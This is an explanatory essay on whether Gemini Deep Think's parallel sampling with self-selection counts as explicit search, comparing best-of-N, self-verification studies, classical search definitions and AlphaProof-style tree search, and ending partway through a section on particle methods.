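# Does Parallel Sampling with Self-Selection Count as Explicit Search?

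## What Deep Think does, and what is in dispute

Gemini Deep Think is a reasoning mode of Gemini, Google's family of large language models. It works on several lines of reasoning for the same problem at once, then gives a single answer. An advanced version reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025. Chess programs search by generating possible continuations, scoring the positions these lead to, and using the scores to choose a move. Deep Think also generates several possibilities and gives one answer, but people disagree about whether this is search in the same sense.

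Part of the disagreement is about what the word "search" means, because a procedure can meet a wide definition without meeting a narrow one. On the wide definition, search means generating candidates, comparing them and keeping the best. The narrow definition covers only what computer scientists call tree search, which means building solutions step by step, scoring the unfinished ones and extending those that score well.

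### One sample and many

A language model takes a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To answer a question, the computer draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process on the longer text until the answer is complete. Because the draws are random, the same question can produce different answers on different runs. One complete attempt is called a sample. Models built for reasoning write out their working before they answer, and this text is called the chain of thought. It can contain false starts, checks and corrections, so a single sample may already include a lot of deliberation.

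Parallel sampling means drawing several samples for the same problem. In the basic case, each sample is generated without access to the others, so five samples could run on five unconnected computers. The selector is whatever then picks one of them.

Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 5. There are 50 multiples of 2 and 20 multiples of 5, but 10 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 50 + 20 − 10 = 60. It is easy to forget the overlap and answer 70. Suppose a model produces five samples, of which three give the answer 70 and two give 60.

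A vote returns 70, which is wrong. A separate scoring model, trained to grade solutions, might give the highest score to a sample that subtracts the ten numbers counted twice, and the system would then return 60. Drawing N samples and returning the one with the highest score is called best-of-N, and here N is 5. In self-selection, the model that wrote the five samples receives them back and picks the best one. It may detect the double counting when it compares the two answers. It may also repeat the mistake, since it made the same one in three of the five samples.

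The model could also combine samples, which is not strictly selection. For example, it could take the counts from one and the correction from another and write a sixth solution.

Olympiad problems limit how a system can choose among its solutions. Voting requires short answers that a program can compare, but an olympiad solution is a proof, often pages long, that will almost never match another word for word. Voting might settle a numerical answer within the proof, but the system still needs another way to judge the argument. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* describes the usual remedy, in which models write several solutions and grade their own work to find the strongest. The article compares this to students who work separately, then meet and submit only their best solution.

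### The olympiad of 2025

The IMO is a yearly contest for school students. Contestants get three problems on each of two days, with 4.5 hours per day, and human experts grade each written proof from 0 to 7, for a maximum of 42 points (Epoch AI, *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*). Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Deep Think solved five of the six problems perfectly, for 35 points. It read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in natural language within the 4.5-hour limit. IMO coordinators graded the proofs by the criteria they use for students.

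OpenAI announced the same score on the same five problems, as the software developer Willison (2025) noted. The olympiad usually has two hard problems, but Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* notes that the 2025 exam had only one, by the ratings of the US team coach Evan Chen. A gold-level score that year therefore showed less about ability on the hardest problems than it would have in most years. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that an AI model had achieved a perfect score by July 2026.

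Google's 2024 entry combined two systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, a silver-medal result. Luong and Lockhart recount that experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and that the computation took two to three days. AlphaProof looked for proofs by searching over possible steps in Lean. A year later, Google got a better score in far less time with a system that wrote ordinary mathematical prose, and its description mentions no formal checker. The change can easily be read as a move away from search.

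### What Google has said about the method

Luong and Lockhart describe the method in two sentences, writing that Deep Think uses "parallel thinking", which lets the model "simultaneously explore and combine multiple possible solutions before giving a final answer" instead of following one linear chain of thought. They also list other ingredients: new reinforcement learning techniques (training by reward), a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and some general hints on how to approach olympiad questions. The score reflects all of these together, so it doesn't measure how much parallel thinking contributed.

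Google gave a somewhat fuller account in August 2025, when it released a version to paying subscribers. *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* says that Gemini generates many ideas at once and considers them together, "even revising or combining different ideas over time". It adds that Google's reinforcement learning encourages the model to use these extended reasoning paths, so part of the skill comes from training. The subscriber version reached only bronze level on the same olympiad problems. It was a faster variation of the olympiad model, which took hours over a hard problem, so the August description covers the olympiad model only if the two worked alike.

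Two further statements go slightly beyond this. Google (2025) stated in its technical report *Gemini 2.5* that Deep Think lets Gemini produce multiple hypotheses and "carefully critique them before arriving at the final answer". TechTalks' *What to know about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think* (2025) quotes a conference remark by Jack Rae, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, about "parallel chains of thought that can integrate with each other". TechTalks illustrates the idea with a model that tries a proof by contradiction on one path while it tests Rolle's theorem and Newton's inequalities on others.

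None of this amounts to an algorithm. Google's public descriptions leave open four things that matter for the dispute:

- How many branches run. Choosing between two attempts can improve an answer only a little, while choosing well among thousands can improve it a great deal.
- Whether the branches communicate while they run. Rae's phrase suggests that they do, but it would also fit a system that merges finished texts at the end.
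- What selects among them. It could be a vote on some part of the answer, a separate scoring model or Gemini itself. If the system merges all the attempts into a new text, there may be no distinct act of selection.
- Whether anything scores unfinished attempts, and drops or extends them accordingly. On the narrow definition of search this is the deciding fact.

The IMO confirmed that the submitted solutions were complete and correct, but Luong and Lockhart say its review did not cover the system or process that produced them.

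The claim that Deep Think selects among its own samples is therefore an inference. Its best support is the technical report's sentence about critique, in which Gemini both produces and criticises the hypotheses. But "Gemini" in a company document can refer to a whole product, which could include a separate scorer that Google did not mention. Press accounts have been more definite than Google. OODA Loop's *Google rolls out Gemini Deep Think AI* calls it a "multi-agent model" that uses the parallel outputs to choose the best answer. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* names self-consistency and Tree-of-Thought as similar earlier methods. Self-consistency is a vote over independent samples, while Tree-of-Thought scores partial solutions and extends the promising ones, so the article compares Deep Think to methods on both sides of the disputed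 line.

One published comparison suggests that Deep Think does more than ordinary best-of-N sampling with the standard model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the subscriber version scored 60.7% on the 2025 olympiad problems with a single submitted answer per problem. The standard Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, a MathArena result that already reflects the best of 32 attempts. However, Deep Think had also received extra training, so the gap may owe as much to better samples as to a better way of handling them.

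### Later disclosures

The most specific statement came two months after the olympiad and concerned programming. An advanced version of Deep Think solved 10 of 12 problems at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, explain that several Gemini agents each propose a solution, run code and tests, and then "iterate the solutions based on all attempts". The attempts clearly share information, and later ones build on earlier ones, so this is more than basic parallel sampling. The mathematics version may not have worked this way in July, because a proof in ordinary prose can't be run against tests to get comparable evidence from outside the model.

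Google went back to describing Deep Think in general terms for the Gemini 3 generation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists it as an optional setting that improves performance "at time of inference", meaning when the model answers a question. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, attributes its results to "advanced parallel reasoning" over several hypotheses at once. The February 2026 upgrade brought higher scores, but neither Google's announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, nor Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, gives a new account of the method.

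Two research publications from the same month are more informative. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*, Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026) used an internal version of Deep Think on open problems, mainly in theoretical computer science. They describe parallel thinking as "exploring multiple proof branches simultaneously" and remark that the approach aligns with earlier research on tree-based search in mathematical reasoning. This is the closest that Google's researchers come to calling Deep Think a search, but they are only noting a similarity. Woodruff and colleagues do not specify whether a branch is a complete independent attempt or a fork in a partial proof. They also added a long chain of verification calls after the model's output, and human experts then checked the results.

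*Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026), the other publication, describes Aletheia, a research agent for mathematics that Google built around Deep Think. A generator writes a candidate solution and a verifier checks it for flaws. A correct candidate becomes the output, one with small faults goes to a reviser, and if a candidate has a critical flaw, the generator starts again. This outer loop is fully explicit, but what happens inside Deep Think, one of its components, remains undisclosed. Luong and Mirrokni also show that Deep Think's score on a set of olympiad-level proofs rises to about 90% as it uses more computation per problem, but they do not separate computation used for more branches from computation used for longer ones.

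Other groups have published more about how their systems are organised. *Turing Agent* (2026) surveys related work, including Danus, in which parallel workers share a graph of established facts and a separate verifier reviews each entry. Such details answer the questions about communication and selection, but the February 2026 accounts of Deep Think did not include them. Google has since moved on to the Gemini 4 models.

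### Why the classification seemed to matter

The dispute matters outside computer science mainly because it bears on an argument about AI risk. The consequentialism claim, whose best-known defender is the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, holds that highly capable cognition must select actions or plans by their expected outcomes. On this view, a system that reliably solves hard enough problems has to consider options, predict where they lead and keep those that lead to the goal. The worry is that such machinery would work for any goal, including one its makers never intended. Arguments in 2021 had already used mathematics as a test case, and an olympiad gold looked like a chance to check the claim. The result looks like evidence against the claim if Deep Think won the gold without search, but it fits the claim if parallel sampling is a form of search.

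Both readings rest on unargued assumptions. Ranking proofs by correctness is different from ranking actions by their effects in the world. And a model without an external search procedure may still search internally, in its chain of thought or hidden computation.

There are three views on the classification. The first is that sampling and choosing is search, because the system generates candidates, compares them and keeps one. This view uses the wide definition, which almost any selector inside Deep Think would satisfy. The second is that Deep Think does not perform tree search, so the comparison with chess engines fails. This view uses the narrow definition, and its proponents would have to abandon it if Google disclosed that Deep Think scores unfinished proofs and uses the scores to guide what it generates next. The third view is based on the strength of the selection rather than the form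 of the procedure. Strength here means how far selection moves the final answer beyond what a single sample would have given. It depends on the number of samples and the accuracy of the selector, and Google has published neither.

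## The view that sampling and choosing is search

The argument that parallel sampling is a form of search relies on the wide definition, in which search means generating candidates, comparing them and keeping the best. Computer scientists have used the word roughly this way since the early decades of AI research, and many still do.

### The classical definition

David Poole and Alan Mackworth list the parts of a search problem in *3.2 State Spaces*, a section of their AI textbook on artint.info. The problem has a set of states, including a start state. Each state allows certain actions, which older writers call operators, and each action leads to a new state. A goal test returns true or false for any state, and a further criterion can specify how good a solution has to be. In their example of a delivery robot, the states are locations in a building and the actions are moves between neighbouring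 locations. A solution is a sequence of moves that takes the robot from its start to its destination.

This defines the problem but not the method. In an earlier edition, under the heading *3 Searching for Solutions*, Poole and Mackworth explain that the method is so often search because someone who sets a problem usually describes how to recognise a solution but not how to produce one.

In their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, distinguished stating a problem from solving it. They held that stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator of potential solutions, and that solving it means generating something that passes the test. They proposed as a general law that an intelligent system solves problems by search, which they described as "generating and progressively modifying symbol structures until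 it produces a solution structure". Symbol structures here are expressions such as equations or descriptions of a chessboard.

The simplest method of this kind is generate-and-test, in which a program produces a complete candidate, tests it, and continues until one passes. Poole and Mackworth introduce it in artint.info's *4.2 Solving CSPs by Searching* as a way of "exhaustively searching" the possible answers. In one of their examples, the task is to find three numbers A, B and C, each from 1 to 4, with A smaller than B and B smaller than C. Generate-and-test goes through all 64 combinations. A program that fills in one number at a time, and drops a combination as soon as it breaks a rule, tests only 8 complete combinations and 16 partial ones. Both programs find the same four solutions. Poole and Mackworth point out that the step-by-step program becomes generate-and-test if it checks the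 rules only once all three numbers are in place. Generate-and-test is therefore a tree search that tests only complete candidates.

The textbook's terminology is less consistent than this suggests. The earlier edition's chapter *4 Reasoning with Constraints* introduces searching as an "alternative" to generate-and-test, although it also notes the equivalence. The newer edition still calls the step-by-step program "the search method" when comparing it with generate-and-test. The textbook therefore supports the wide definition, but it sometimes uses the narrow one.

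### Best-of-N as a tree with one level

Best-of-N fits the classical definition of search with little adjustment. The start state is the problem statement. An action adds one complete attempt, so the possible next states are all the texts the model could write. The model samples N of them, and the selector examines each. The tree has one level and N branches.

*Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) gives a more general translation. A state is the problem plus the "thoughts" (stretches of text) written so far. The language model proposes next thoughts, and it can do this by sampling several independently. If a thought may be as long as a whole solution, best-of-N is the case in which the process stops after one step. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) similarly describes a single chain of thought, and a vote over many chains, as special cases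 of its own tree method with "limited depth and breadth".

The selector matches the goal test less closely. A goal test can reject every candidate, but best-of-N returns its highest-scoring sample even if all N are wrong. Only a selector that accepts or rejects each candidate, such as a proof checker, fits the definition exactly. But if this difference disqualified best-of-N, it would also disqualify chess programs. Newell and Simon observe that these programs judge most lines of play by approximate and often mistaken measures, because no practical test shows which early moves will win.

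A finer translation treats each token as an action. The tree then has a level for every token, and one sample is a single path from the problem statement to a finished answer. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018) studied similar procedures in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, before large language models existed. They assume a policy, a probability distribution over sequences of actions, which a language model also provides. Their simplest procedure draws whole sequences from the policy, up to a maximum length, until one reaches a goal. They present it as a tree search algorithm, even though it never scores how promising an unfinished sequence is.

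They also prove that the procedure takes at most d/p steps on average, where d is the maximum length of a draw and p is the total probability that one draw reaches a goal within that length. This is because it needs 1/p draws on average, and each draw takes at most d steps. With sequences of up to 1,000 steps and a success rate of 1 in 50, the bound is 50,000 steps. A refinement of the procedure handles cases where nobody knows a suitable maximum length. On 1,000 levels of the puzzle game Sokoban, it was competitive with an established planning program, though a second algorithm that explores the tree systematically did better.

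This is evidence for the wide view, because it shows specialists applying even the term "tree search" to repeated sampling. However, the parallel with self-selection is incomplete, because in Sokoban the program can check with certainty whether it has solved a level, while a model that picks among its own proofs has to rely on its own judgement.

### How researchers use the word today

Some researchers call the method search. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) call generating many responses and selecting the best "sampling-based search", and they classify it as an instance of generate-and-test. In image generation, *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) uses "Random Search" to mean producing n complete images independently and keeping the highest-scoring one. It lists this alongside beam search, which keeps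 several unfinished images and extends them, as a strategy of the same general kind.

*A Survey on Parallel Reasoning* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) says that parallel reasoning "mimics a breadth-first search by exploring multiple paths at once". It defines parallel reasoning as splitting or copying a question, running the model on all the parts or copies at the same time, and combining the results into one answer. In best-of-N, the system copies the question and keeps the highest-scoring answer.

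The comparison with breadth-first search is loose. That method examines every option at one depth before going deeper. Independent samples each run straight to the end, and several may take the same route. Even if a whole attempt counts as one step, so that there is no deeper level, breadth-first search would cover every option, while sampling may miss some. Wang and colleagues place best-of-N in a different category from Tree of Thoughts, which they describe as a tree search. Their remark therefore supports calling parallel sampling search only in the wide sense.

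Other researchers reject even that. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), repeated sampling treats complete candidates separately, whereas search keeps track of partial candidates and evaluates them to decide what to explore next. Usage alone therefore can't settle the question, but it does show that the wide sense of "search" is an ordinary technical one.

The distinction doesn't always affect results, because a procedure can have the form of a tree search without gaining anything from it. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) describes a workflow-planning experiment with the small model GPT-4o mini, in which a tree method seemed to find better candidates than independent sampling. Independent sampling matched it once it used the same prompt, so the advantage had come from the prompt's wording. This was one experiment on one model, and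 it doesn't show that trees are useless.

### One model as writer and judge

The study by Zhao and colleagues is the most detailed test of parallel sampling with self-selection, in which the same model writes the candidates and judges them. The researchers, all at Google Research, used the September 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is far weaker than current models. The model had no access to correct answers, proof checkers or other tools.

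For each question, the model wrote 200 responses and checked each one up to 50 times. In each check, it rewrote the response as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, looked for errors, and judged the response correct or incorrect. The average of these judgments was the response's score. If the leading responses scored within five percentage points of one another but gave different answers, the model compared each pair 100 times. The response that won the most pairings became the final answer.

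The table shows how many questions each method answered correctly. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students. The table includes o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, for comparison.

| Benchmark | Gemini, one sample | Gemini, vote over 200 | Gemini, self-selection from 200 | o1-preview, one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, second exam (15 questions) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
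| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 | 428 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 | 131 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 | 95 |

Self-selection beat voting on all four benchmarks. Each figure comes from a single run, so the one-question lead over o1-preview on AIME is weak evidence of a real difference. The improvement over a single Gemini sample is large on every benchmark except MATH, where the model already did well. Voting over 1,000 samples gave nearly the same results as voting over 200. A vote converges on the model's most common answer, and more samples don't help if that answer is wrong.

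On one AIME question, only one of the 200 responses reached the correct answer, 601, while 124 answered 1, so a vote would have returned 1. In the checks, the correct response scored 98%, the best response with a different wrong answer scored 76%, and the popular wrong answer scored 36%. The model's checks identified a solution that it almost never generated, which is the gap between testing and generating that Newell and Simon described.

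Zhao and colleagues also found that the selector was more accurate when it had more candidates to choose from, even though a larger pool contains more wrong answers that could fool it. They measured this on questions with at least one correct response, leaving out those that voting already solved and those on which nearly all responses were right or nearly all were wrong. They call the effect implicit scaling and attribute it to how well the responses are written. A correct answer can rest on a sloppy argument, which the selector may reject, and a larger pool is more likely to include a correct answer with a rigorous argument. A larger pool therefore makes a correct response both more likely to appear and easier to recognise.

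This good judgement depended on the pairwise comparisons and the instructions to rewrite each response. Without the comparisons, self-selection on MATH scored 457, slightly below the vote. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the full procedure would cost about $650 per AIME question, or about $200 if a cheaper first round of checks removed the weakest candidates.

Models judged responses poorly when given simple instructions. The researchers built a test from hard cases left over from their experiments and gave it to other models. When shown a single wrong response, GPT-4o recognised the error 31% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 22.5% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. When shown a correct and a wrong response together, GPT-4o picked the correct one 43% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, while the reasoning model o1-preview did so 84.5% of the time. Because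 the cases were chosen for their difficulty, these scores understate how well the models judged ordinary answers.

Later models still lose many correct answers at this stage. *LoHoSearch* (2026), a benchmark of hard questions that require long web research, tests DeepSeek-V4-Flash with 16 independent responses per question. A single response was correct 9.3% of the time, and at least one of the 16 was correct for 38.3% of questions. Choosing the response in which the model was most confident gave a correct answer for 24.6% of questions. That is much better than a single response, but it misses more than a third of the questions for which a correct answer was available.

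These experiments show that a model can find rare solutions by sampling and judging its own work. Whether Deep Think works this way is unclear, since Google hasn't disclosed its selection method.

### Two drafts of a letter

On the wide definition, a writer who drafts a letter twice and sends the better draft has carried out a search, because the writer generated candidates, compared them and kept the best. A definition that covers something so ordinary might not distinguish anything.

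This definition excludes some cases. A model that writes one answer and returns it unexamined doesn't qualify, because it hasn't compared candidates. A system that merges all its attempts into a new text, without ranking or rejecting any, doesn't clearly qualify either. If Deep Think only merges, it counts as search only under a wider definition that includes any use of several candidates.

Newell and Simon use the word "search" even more broadly. They discuss a program that solves the equation AX + B = CX + D by subtracting and dividing until X stands alone. Every step brings it closer to the solution and it never considers an alternative, but they call this a search whose tree has one branch at each level. In that sense, a single chain of thought could also be a search, and the word would no longer distinguish Deep Think from a model that answers once. A definition that preserves this distinction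 has to require at least two candidates.

Even with two or more candidates, following the procedure does not guarantee better answers. If the selector's scores for 200 samples are pure noise, the system still generates, compares and keeps the highest scorer, but its answers are no better on average than a single sample. A definition based only on the steps puts this system in the same class as the one that found the single correct answer among 200.

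### Search by degrees

A defender of the wide view can accept all this and reply that search comes in degrees. Newell and Simon treat chess this way. They report that the programs of their time examined trees of sometimes a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred, and they regard both as searching. On this view, the letter writer with two drafts also searches, but very little.

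The reply is sound, but it makes the answer "yes, it is search" much less informative. Someone who hears that Deep Think searches will probably think of a chess engine, but something close to the letter writer would meet the wide definition equally well. The amount of search also doesn't indicate how capable a system is. Newell and Simon stress that a system with enough knowledge goes almost directly to a solution, because its generator seldom produces bad candidates. A gold medal won with four samples per problem would suggest an excellent generator, while selection might matter much more if the system needed a million.

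A useful threshold would therefore have to depend on how many different candidates the system considers, which can be far fewer than the number of samples. In the AIME example, the 200 responses contained only 15 different answers. The threshold would also have to depend on how reliably the selector separates good candidates from bad ones, since otherwise the selector with random scores would pass. Any exact cut-off would be a matter of convention, but these two quantities would at least distinguish the letter writer from the system that Zhao and colleagues built.

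Another possible threshold is whether the process modifies earlier candidates. It comes from the lecture the wide view draws on, where Newell and Simon's definition includes "progressively modifying" structures as well as generating them. In discussing the equation, they emphasise that the program produces each expression by changing the previous one, not independently. But elsewhere in the lecture they describe problem solving as generating possible solutions until one passes the test, so they can't have meant modification as a strict requirement. If they had, basic parallel sampling would fail it, because no sample affects the next. The programming version of Deep Think would pass, since its agents revise their solutions using all earlier attempts. Google's descriptions don't establish whether the version that won olympiad gold would pass.

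## The view that it is not tree search

The narrow definition of explicit search includes only tree search, which scores unfinished solutions and extends the promising ones. In basic parallel sampling, the system completes each sample before evaluating it, so a system that only samples and selects does not meet this definition, however many samples it draws.

### How AlphaProof searches

AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that mastered chess, shogi and Go, uses Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaProof adapts this method to mathematics. It works in Lean, where each state of a proof lists what has been proved and what remains to be proved. A short command called a tactic carries out one logical step, which produces a new state. For example, in a proof that some prime number is larger than n, a useful tactic introduces the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. The original problem is the root of the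 tree, and each tactic the program tries adds a branch.

A neural network with 3 billion parameters guides the search. Given a state, it suggests tactics, assigns each a probability and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe a cycle that repeats until Lean accepts a proof or disproof, or the computing budget runs out:

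1. Choose a node. Starting from the root, the program follows the most attractive tactic at each state until it reaches a state that it has not yet expanded.
2. Expand it. The network proposes several tactics for that state and Lean runs them. The program discards those that fail and merges those that lead to the same place.
3. Estimate its value. The network estimates how many steps remain. Other versions of the method continue from the new state to a finished result and score that instead.
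4. Pass the estimate back up. The program updates its records for every tactic on the path from the root, so the next cycle starts with better information.

In the first step, "most attractive" means the highest value of Q + c × P × √N / (n + 1). Q rises as the estimated distance to a finished proof falls. P is the network's probability for the tactic, n is how often the program has followed it from this state, N is the total for all tactics there, and c sets the weight of the second term. Suppose c is 1 and the program has followed tactic A 15 times and tactic B once. If A has a Q of 0.6 and a P of 0.7, it scores 0.6 + 0.7 × 4/16, or about 0.78. If B has a Q of 0.5 and a P of 0.3, it scores 0.5 + 0.3 × 4/2, or 1.1. The program follows B, although A has the higher Q, because it has followed B only once.

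When a tactic splits a goal into parts that all need proof, AlphaProof prioritizes the part that looks hardest and uses that part's value as the value of the whole state. It also keeps a single tree for the entire attempt, so it can go back to any state it has visited, whereas a chess program has to commit to a move and search again from the new position.

When Hubert and colleagues raised AlphaProof's average search budget per problem from 2 minutes to 12 hours on one of Google's AI chips, the share of past olympiad problems it solved rose from 33.2% to 43.7%. Extra training on variants of the target problem raised the share further, to 58.3%. Each of the three proofs that AlphaProof found at the 2024 olympiad took two to three days of this extra training, so tree search alone didn't win the silver medal. The 2024 entry also included a stage much like parallel sampling. For problems that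 asked for an answer as well as a proof, a Gemini model generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of them.

### What independent samples lack

Compared with this procedure, one-shot parallel sampling lacks three things:

- Scores for unfinished attempts. The selector sees only complete solutions, so a sample that goes wrong in its second line still runs to the last.
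- Effort moved towards promising branches. Each sample gets its own run whatever the others have found. AlphaProof can spend most of its budget on one part of the tree.
- Return to an earlier point. If a sample is right for nine steps and wrong in the tenth, the system can't restart from the ninth. It can only hope that another sample gets all ten right.

A model may still notice a mistake and go back within its own chain of thought, but nothing outside the sample directs it to.

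### A proof in ten steps

A small calculation shows how much these features can help. Suppose a proof needs ten steps, and a model gets each step right half the time, independently of the others. A full attempt is correct with probability (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. A system that samples complete proofs and recognises a correct one therefore needs 1,024 attempts on average, which means writing 10,240 steps.

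With a reliable check after each step, the model retries a step until it passes. This takes two tries on average, so the whole proof takes about 20 step attempts. Checking each step reduces the work roughly 500-fold because an error in the seventh step requires only another try at that step, and the model keeps the first six.

With a stronger model that gets each step right 95% of the time, a single full attempt succeeds about 60% of the time. The sampling system needs 1.7 attempts on average, or about 17 steps, while the version that checks each step needs between 10 and 11 steps. Four independent samples include at least one correct proof 97% of the time. Tree search can therefore add little, and the checks could easily use more compute than they save.

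But the strong model's advantage depends on the length of the proof. Over 100 steps, its chance of a flawless attempt falls to about 1 in 170. Sampling would then take nearly 17,000 steps on average, while checking each step would take about 105. A better model therefore raises the problem length at which tree search becomes worthwhile, but doesn't make tree search obsolete.

The calculation also relies on perfect checks. Suppose the check passes every correct step but also one in five wrong steps. For the weaker model, a step that passes is then right five times in six, and all ten steps are right only 16% of the time. That is still far better than 1 in 1,024, but most of the finished proofs are wrong. In mathematics, a valid step can also lead nowhere. Lean can confirm that AlphaProof's tactics are legitimate, but AlphaProof has only its network's estimate of whether they bring the proof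 closer.

### Experiments with imperfect scores

Proofs in ordinary prose have no equivalent of Lean, so researchers often use a process reward model, which is trained to score the individual steps of a solution. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tests whether such scores make tree search better than best-of-N. It uses a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family and its matching process reward model on 23 sets of mathematics problems.

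Best-of-N with eight samples, which picks the sample whose last step scores highest, averaged 72.7%. Beam search, which keeps several unfinished solutions and extends the best, averaged 71.9%, and Monte Carlo tree search averaged 71.2%. Neither differed significantly from best-of-N, and the tree methods generated considerably more text. A third method, which always extended the highest-scoring unfinished solution anywhere in the tree, averaged only 46.0%.

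The problem was largely due to unreliable scores. A step's score had a correlation of about 0.5 with whether the answer was correct near the end of a solution, but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. The scores were also less reliable on kinds of problem that were not in the reward model's training data. Tree search depends on the early scores, which best-of-N can ignore. The Monte Carlo version avoided them by running each new branch to a finished solution and using only the final score, which may explain why it had the best average rank of the tree methods. At least one of the eight samples was correct 79.8% of the time, so better scoring could have improved best-of-N as well.

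The study covers one fairly small model and one scorer. It is good evidence that weak step scores can cancel the benefit of tree search, but it doesn't test tree search with reliable checks.

Extra computation can make tree search worse. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) applied an AlphaZero-style search to Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 that they had trained further for two tasks, GSM8K and Game24. GSM8K consists of school-level math word problems, and in Game24 the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The table gives average accuracy at three computation budgets for the standard search and for ReSCALE, their repaired version.

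| Task | Method | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | AlphaZero-style | 56.0% | 56.7% | 53.6% |
| GSM8K | ReSCALE | 55.1% | 57.9% | 58.4% |
| Game24 | AlphaZero-style | 74.4% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Game24 | ReSCALE | 71.6% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

The standard search lost three points on GSM8K at the largest budget. Its drop on Game24 was only slightly larger than the variation between settings. Ugadiarov and colleagues examined trees that had led to wrong answers and found that the search kept returning to a few options it had favoured early. It chose its next step by how often it had visited each option, so a larger budget strengthened the early bias.

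ReSCALE divides the budget more evenly among the candidate steps. With eight candidates and 24 simulations, it first gives each candidate one simulation and drops the worse half. The remaining four get two simulations each, and the last two get four each. ReSCALE also adds a little random noise to the initial ranking to vary which candidates enter. In a separate test on GSM8K, accuracy was 60.1% with both the elimination rounds and the noise. It fell by 4.7 points without the elimination rounds and by 1.7 points without the noise.

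On Game24, best-of-N with 32 samples scored 54.1%, about 30 points below both versions of tree search, which generated a similar amount of text. On GSM8K it scored 53.4%, and the gap was only a few points. In Game24, much as in the ten-step proof, an early mistake can ruin the whole attempt. With the numbers 4, 4, 6 and 8, for example, (4 + 8) × (6 − 4) gives 24, but a player who starts by multiplying the two fours can no longer reach it. A weak model that often makes such mistakes gains a lot from abandoning those attempts early. Cinquin and colleagues used a stronger mathematics model on other kinds of problem, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

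Tree search is also still used where formal checks are available. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a system that reached gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad problems by combining informal reasoning with a guided search for Lean proofs. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) places AlphaProof in a continuing line of work in which a trained model proposes tactics and a search procedure backtracks when they fail. Deep Think's medal showed that a system could reach this level in ordinary prose, not that tree search had stopped working.

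### How little a chess player searches

The LessWrong post *Reasoning is not search a chess example* argues more broadly against treating reasoning as tree search. It responds to the expectation that language models would surpass humans once tree search was added. The writer, p.b., describes a winning combination from an online game that required a rook move that gave check and also stopped White's queen from protecting a particular square. Only one move did both. Constraints that rule out nearly every option leave almost nothing to search, and p.b. says most of the work was finding such constraints and then moves that satisfied them, with very little looking ahead.

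A commenter objected that good search programs also avoid most of the tree. Alpha-beta pruning, a standard technique in chess programs, stops examining a move once it can't beat one already found. Suppose one move guarantees a draw, and the first reply examined to another move wins the program's queen for nothing. The program can reject the second move without looking at the other replies. If it examines the best moves first, it skips much of the tree, so a player that examines only a small tree may still be searching.

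p.b. answered that the technique was familiar and beside the point. Human players narrow the options by using structure that may be new and specific to the position, and no existing pruning method comes close, which is why programs still examine vastly more positions than people do.

Both sides are partly right. The post describes several rook moves, White's replies to them and a line that p.b. rejected because of where it led. That is a tree search on the narrow definition, but it is tiny, so the example is better evidence about how much search a good player needs than about whether the player searches at all. AlphaProof also needed less search as its network learned which tactics to try first. Hubert and colleagues report that the final version solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with 300 simulations per problem, a level that earlier versions could not reach even with far more search.

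### Methods between sampling and tree search

Several recent methods add some of the missing features to parallel sampling without building a full tree.

Particle methods add two of them: scores for unfinished attempts and a way to shift effort between attempts. The program writes N attempts in parallel, a piece at a time, and a scoring model estimates each one's chance of ending in a correct answer. The program then draws a new set of N from the old one, favouring attempts whose scores have risen. Suppose four attempts have equal scores, and after the next piece their scores are 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0. The new set of four will contain 2.4 copies of the first on average and none of the last. The copies then continue separately.

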